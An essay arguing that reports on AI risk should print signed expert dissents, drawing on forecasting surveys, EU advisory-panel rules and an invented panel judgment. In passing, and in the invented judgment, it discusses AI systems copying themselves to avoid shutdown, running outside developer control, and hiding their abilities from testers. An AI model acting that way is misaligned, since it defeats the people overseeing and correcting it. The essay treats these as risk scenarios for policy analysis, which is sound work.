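A policymaker who hears one expert put the chance of losing control of AI at 15 percent and another put it at 75 needs to know why they differ. In an intelligence estimate, the dissenting agency can explain itself beside the judgment it disputes. The argument for doing the same in reports on AI risk has four premises:

1. Experts on AI risk disagree because they make different assumptions, and they can say what those assumptions are.
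2. The right policy depends on which assumption is true.
3. A signed dissent tells readers about the disagreement better than an average or the phrase "some experts disagree".
4. The dissent reaches the person who makes the decision.

### Whether experts can name the assumptions they disagree about

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, spent eight weeks investigating why thoughtful people disagree about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group were specialists, many of whom the study's funder had recommended. The two sides debated online and in paired video calls, where each had to summarise the other's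 view.

They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10 percent and finished at 0.12. The median concerned participant went from 25 percent to 20. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of it to four expectations about the long run:

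- how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

A dissenter could state any of these in a sentence, but finding out who is right would be much harder. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

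Part of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group by observing that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. An official can't commission a test of which starting point is right.

The institute chose these participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how experts in general divide. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group of 111 experts and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control, and those in the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. One of the clearest differences was over the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety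 researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

Field suggests that ignorance explains some of the disagreement. Of the experts surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Yet the median sceptic in the 2023 study spent 80 hours on the project and hardly changed their view, so ignorance can't explain all of the disagreement.

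Moral values don't seem to be the main source of disagreement either. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what optimists and pessimists about AI said on a popular podcast, and concludes that they differ mostly over cause and effect, forecasts, and what intelligence and control are. This supports including dissents, because a moral disagreement would be for politicians to settle rather than experts. But people may not give their real reasons on a podcast.

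Attributed dissents can show only part of the uncertainty in expert forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts about AI. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which a report has to show with probabilities or ranges.

Experts also worry about different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025–2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of lists, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if everyone had chosen at random. A dissent therefore has to dispute a particular judgment, because one about "AI risk" in general would tell readers very little.

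### Whether the assumption changes the policy

One sceptic in the 2023 study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance, since both are far too high. On that view, officials can act without knowing which experts are right.

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on cheap measures to prevent it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a safety measure would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure is worth $2 billion to someone who puts the probability at 2 percent and $40 billion to someone who puts it at 40 percent. Both would support it if it cost less than $2 billion, and neither would if it cost more than $40 billion, so they disagree only if the price is in between. For a loss as large as human extinction, that range would start much higher, and both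 might support measures that look very expensive today.

A survey reported in November by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, gives this view some support. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But that majority combines supporters of both options, and stopping would mean giving up far more than slowing down.

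Assumptions can matter even when two experts give the same probability. Suppose both say 2 percent, one because she expects dangerous goals to be rare in AI systems and the other because he expects governments to regulate in time. An official who took the second expert's low figure as a reason not to regulate would remove the basis for that figure. Some forecasters do reason like the second expert. Of the six concerned participants in the 2023 study who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously.

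### What a signed dissent adds to a number

Suppose that six experts on a panel of ten put the chance of some disaster at 2 percent and the other four put it at 40. The mean is:

(6 × 2 + 4 × 40) ÷ 10 = 17.2 percent

Six of the ten panelists said 2 percent and four said 40, so the mean is 17.2 percent, which none of them believes. The median is 2 percent, and it would be the same if the four had said 3 percent or 90. If two of the six switched to 40 percent, the median would jump to 40, while the mean would rise only to 24.8.

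The mean is still useful to an official who has to act today. An official who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should treat the probability as 17.2 percent, which makes the safety measure worth $17.2 billion and a good buy at $10 billion. An official who used the median would value it at $2 billion and reject it. The policy therefore depends on which average the official uses, a choice that has nothing to do with AI.

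Neither average shows that there is a disagreement to investigate. A study that established which camp was right before the official paid the $10 billion would raise the average gain from $7.2 billion to $12 billion, because the official would then buy only if the four were right. To commission that study, the official has to know what the two camps disagree about.

An average also leaves out experts who refuse to give a number. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) discusses an essay arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. She strongly disagrees with the essay about the risk, but has some sympathy for its objection. Experts who raise this objection could still write a dissent like INR's in 2002, which held that the evidence did not support the judgment.

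Writing "some experts disagree" is worse than reporting either average, because the phrase would be true of the panel of ten and also of a panel where one expert said 3 percent and everyone else said 2 percent.

A signed dissent can still be too vague to be informative. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, so readers know how worried he is. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A "meaningful risk" could be 2 percent or 40 percent, which makes the phrase as vague as the "serious possibility" that troubled Sherman Kent.

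### Whether the dissent reaches the decision-maker

The weakest premise is that policymakers will see the dissents. The dissents on Iraq were clear enough in the full estimate, but the white paper and the speeches left most of them out. Few senators read the 90-page estimate, and ministers are no more likely to read a long report on AI.

Many AI reports have the advantage of being public. INR could not correct the president in 2003 without revealing secrets, but if a minister quotes only the main text of a public report, the dissenter can object the same day. This doesn't help with company reports that leave out the important evidence.

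Two rules would make ministers more likely to heed a dissent. Any summary that repeats a disputed judgment should include the dissent in one sentence, which the dissenter has approved. A dissenter should also attend when the authors brief ministers, because in 2002 and 2003 objections made in person changed speeches that written objections had not changed. Neither rule can make a minister listen, but printing a dissent takes only a few lines, and legislators and journalists can use it even if the minister ignores it.

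### An invented judgment with two dissents and an alternative

The following judgment is invented, as are the panel and the names.

> *Main text.* There is almost no chance (about 2 percent) that by the end of 2030 an AI system will run for 30 days on computers outside its developer's control while people try to shut it down. Six of our ten members hold this view. Our confidence is low, because we rely mainly on tests in which models failed to copy themselves and keep running. *Dissent from the conclusion (Marsh, Pereira, Tanaka and Vogel).* We put the chance at about 40 percent. The majority assumes that models will not learn to hide their abilities from testers before 2030. We think they probably will. We would go below 10 percent if, by the end of 2028, testers could reliably catch models that researchers had trained to hide an ability. *Dissent from the reasons (Ruiz).* I agree with the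 2 percent, but because a capable model needs expensive computers, whose owners would notice it. The tests do not persuade me, because models may recognise them as tests. I would no longer accept the conclusion if a capable model could run on an ordinary office computer. *An alternative that none of us holds.* A system might survive because people protect it. For example, a government could steal a model, lose control of it and hide the fact. Unexplained purchases of computing power after the theft of a model would make this more likely.

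A reader of this page knows what evidence the four dissenters would accept against their view, and by when. Ruiz is one of the six but agrees only on a condition, which an official can check by watching the price of computing. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 had a similar weakness, because it depended mainly on the limits of the models' abilities.

The numbers are essential because words alone would make the dissent look like a minor disagreement. In the table of terms that US intelligence agencies use, 2 percent is "almost no chance" and 40 percent is "unlikely".

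The main disagreement fits in one sentence of a summary: "Six of ten members put the chance at about 2 percent and four put it at about 40 percent, mainly because they disagree about whether models will learn to hide their abilities from testers."

### Who has the right to dissent, and from whose text

AI experts have no legal right to dissent like the one US intelligence agencies have. But an institution can create one by rule, as the European Union has done for other scientific advisers. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the EU's food safety panels decide by majority and "minority opinions shall be recorded". For its own scientific committees, the European Commission (2008) also required minority opinions to name the members who held them. The general rules for the Commission's expert groups, which the European Ombudsman quotes, let members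 who vote against an opinion or abstain attach a summary of their reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which created the EU's new scientific panel on AI, does not require anyone to record dissents. The panel can warn the EU's AI Office about a dangerous model if a simple majority of its members agree, and the office then has two weeks to deal with the warning. If 30 of the 60 members saw a danger and 30 did not, there would be no warning, and the concerns of those who saw the danger could go unrecorded.

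The panel could fix this itself, because it adopts its own rules of procedure by simple majority, with the agreement of its secretariat. This would be a good time to do so, because members were still working out the scope of their first projects on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

The EU's member states advise on AI through a separate board, whose rules are worse in this respect. When the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) votes in writing, a country that does not reply in time counts as agreeing, so a reader of the result can't tell whether a country supported the decision or missed the deadline.

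Another objection is that a dissent needs a main text to disagree with, and AI risk reports have no director to decide what that text says. But the International AI Safety Report has a Chair with final responsibility, and on a panel that votes, the majority can decide. If a panel splits evenly, it can print two signed paragraphs, as Allen Dulles did in 1956 when all his colleagues disagreed with him. The objection does hold for surveys, which have no common text. Survey reports should instead give the spread of answers and the reasons for them.

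### Fringe views

A signed dissent can give an eccentric opinion more prominence than it deserves. But a panel that barred fringe views would first have to decide which views were fringe. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both are well-known researchers, and a panel chosen by either of them might regard the other's view as fringe.

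Screening dissents by their form would be safer. A panel could require dissenters to identify the judgment they dispute, state the assumption behind their disagreement, give a probability or explain why no number is justified, and name an observation that would change their minds. The report should print the number of members who support the dissent next to it. A count such as "one member of 60" is a good protection against false balance, and a panel that omits it deserves to be criticized for false balance.

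Cotra gives a reason not to set the bar too high. Science is designed to accept new claims slowly. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, some 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus. But people remember Arrhenius because he was right, and have forgotten most of the other lone voices of his time.

Sixty members could also each write a dissent, which would make the report as unreadable as the US estimates on the Soviet Union from the 1960s. Limiting dissents to the key judgments and letting members co-sign each other's dissents would prevent most of this.

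### Company interests and frightened experts

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI are employed by the companies that sell it. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from harms such as those of data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Others suspect the companies of playing down the danger to avoid regulation.

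Executives have conflicting interests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A pause would delay their products, which makes the warning more credible, but it could also protect the leading companies from competitors. Safety researchers also have a stake, since their funding depends on people taking the risk seriously.

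The EU panel deals with conflicts of interest by excluding anyone who works for an AI provider, or has a contract with one that could affect their independence, and by publishing members' declarations of interest. The exclusion makes sense for people who vote on warnings about those companies' models, but it would shut out the people who have seen unreleased systems if it applied to every report. A report could let them sign dissents and print their employer beside their name, so that readers could judge whether the view serves the company's interests.

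Company employees may also fear losing their jobs if they sign a dissent, especially after OpenAI's dismissals in October. Some people speak out only as they leave. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes". A resignation attracts attention, but someone who has left can no longer see the company's evidence or object to its next risk report.

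If signing a dissent would put an employee at risk, the panel's secretariat could check the person's identity and publish only their role and interests, for example "a researcher at a company that trains advanced models". Readers could not then question the dissenter, and in a small field colleagues might still guess the name. An unsigned dissent is therefore much less useful than a signed one, but it is better than leaving readers to assume that the person agreed.

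### Where a dissent and an aggregate can stand together

Some decisions need a single number. A government can't use both 2 percent and 40 percent in the same budget line, and an insurer has to charge one premium. A report can provide that number and still include a dissent. For the panel of ten, it could give 17.2 percent as the figure to use if someone has to act now, show that six members' estimates are near 2 percent and four are near 40, and print the dissent underneath.

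Aggregates are also better at showing how expert opinion changes. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. A single dissent can't show a trend like that, and it goes out of date, so it should carry its own date.

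A report would do best to combine an aggregate forecast under each assumption with a dissent about which assumption is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did part of this by asking for many of its forecasts under specific scenarios for AI progress, which partly isolated the extra risk from rapid progress.

The invented panel shows how it would work. Suppose all ten members agree that the chance of the disaster is 45 percent if models learn to hide their abilities and 1 percent if they don't. The report can print both figures without any dissent. The members' overall estimates then depend only on how likely they think it is that models will learn to hide their abilities:

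| Group | Chance that models learn to hide their abilities | Overall chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Six members | 2% | 0.02 × 45% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2% |
| Four members | 89% | 0.89 × 45% + 0.11 × 1% ≈ 40% |

An official who saw this table would know that the whole disagreement was about one technical question, and could pay for research on it.

Disagreements on real panels will rarely be so simple. If the people in the 2023 study had made such a table, answering any single question would have left most of the gap between them. A report should state the remaining gap too, so that readers don't expect one piece of research to settle the argument.
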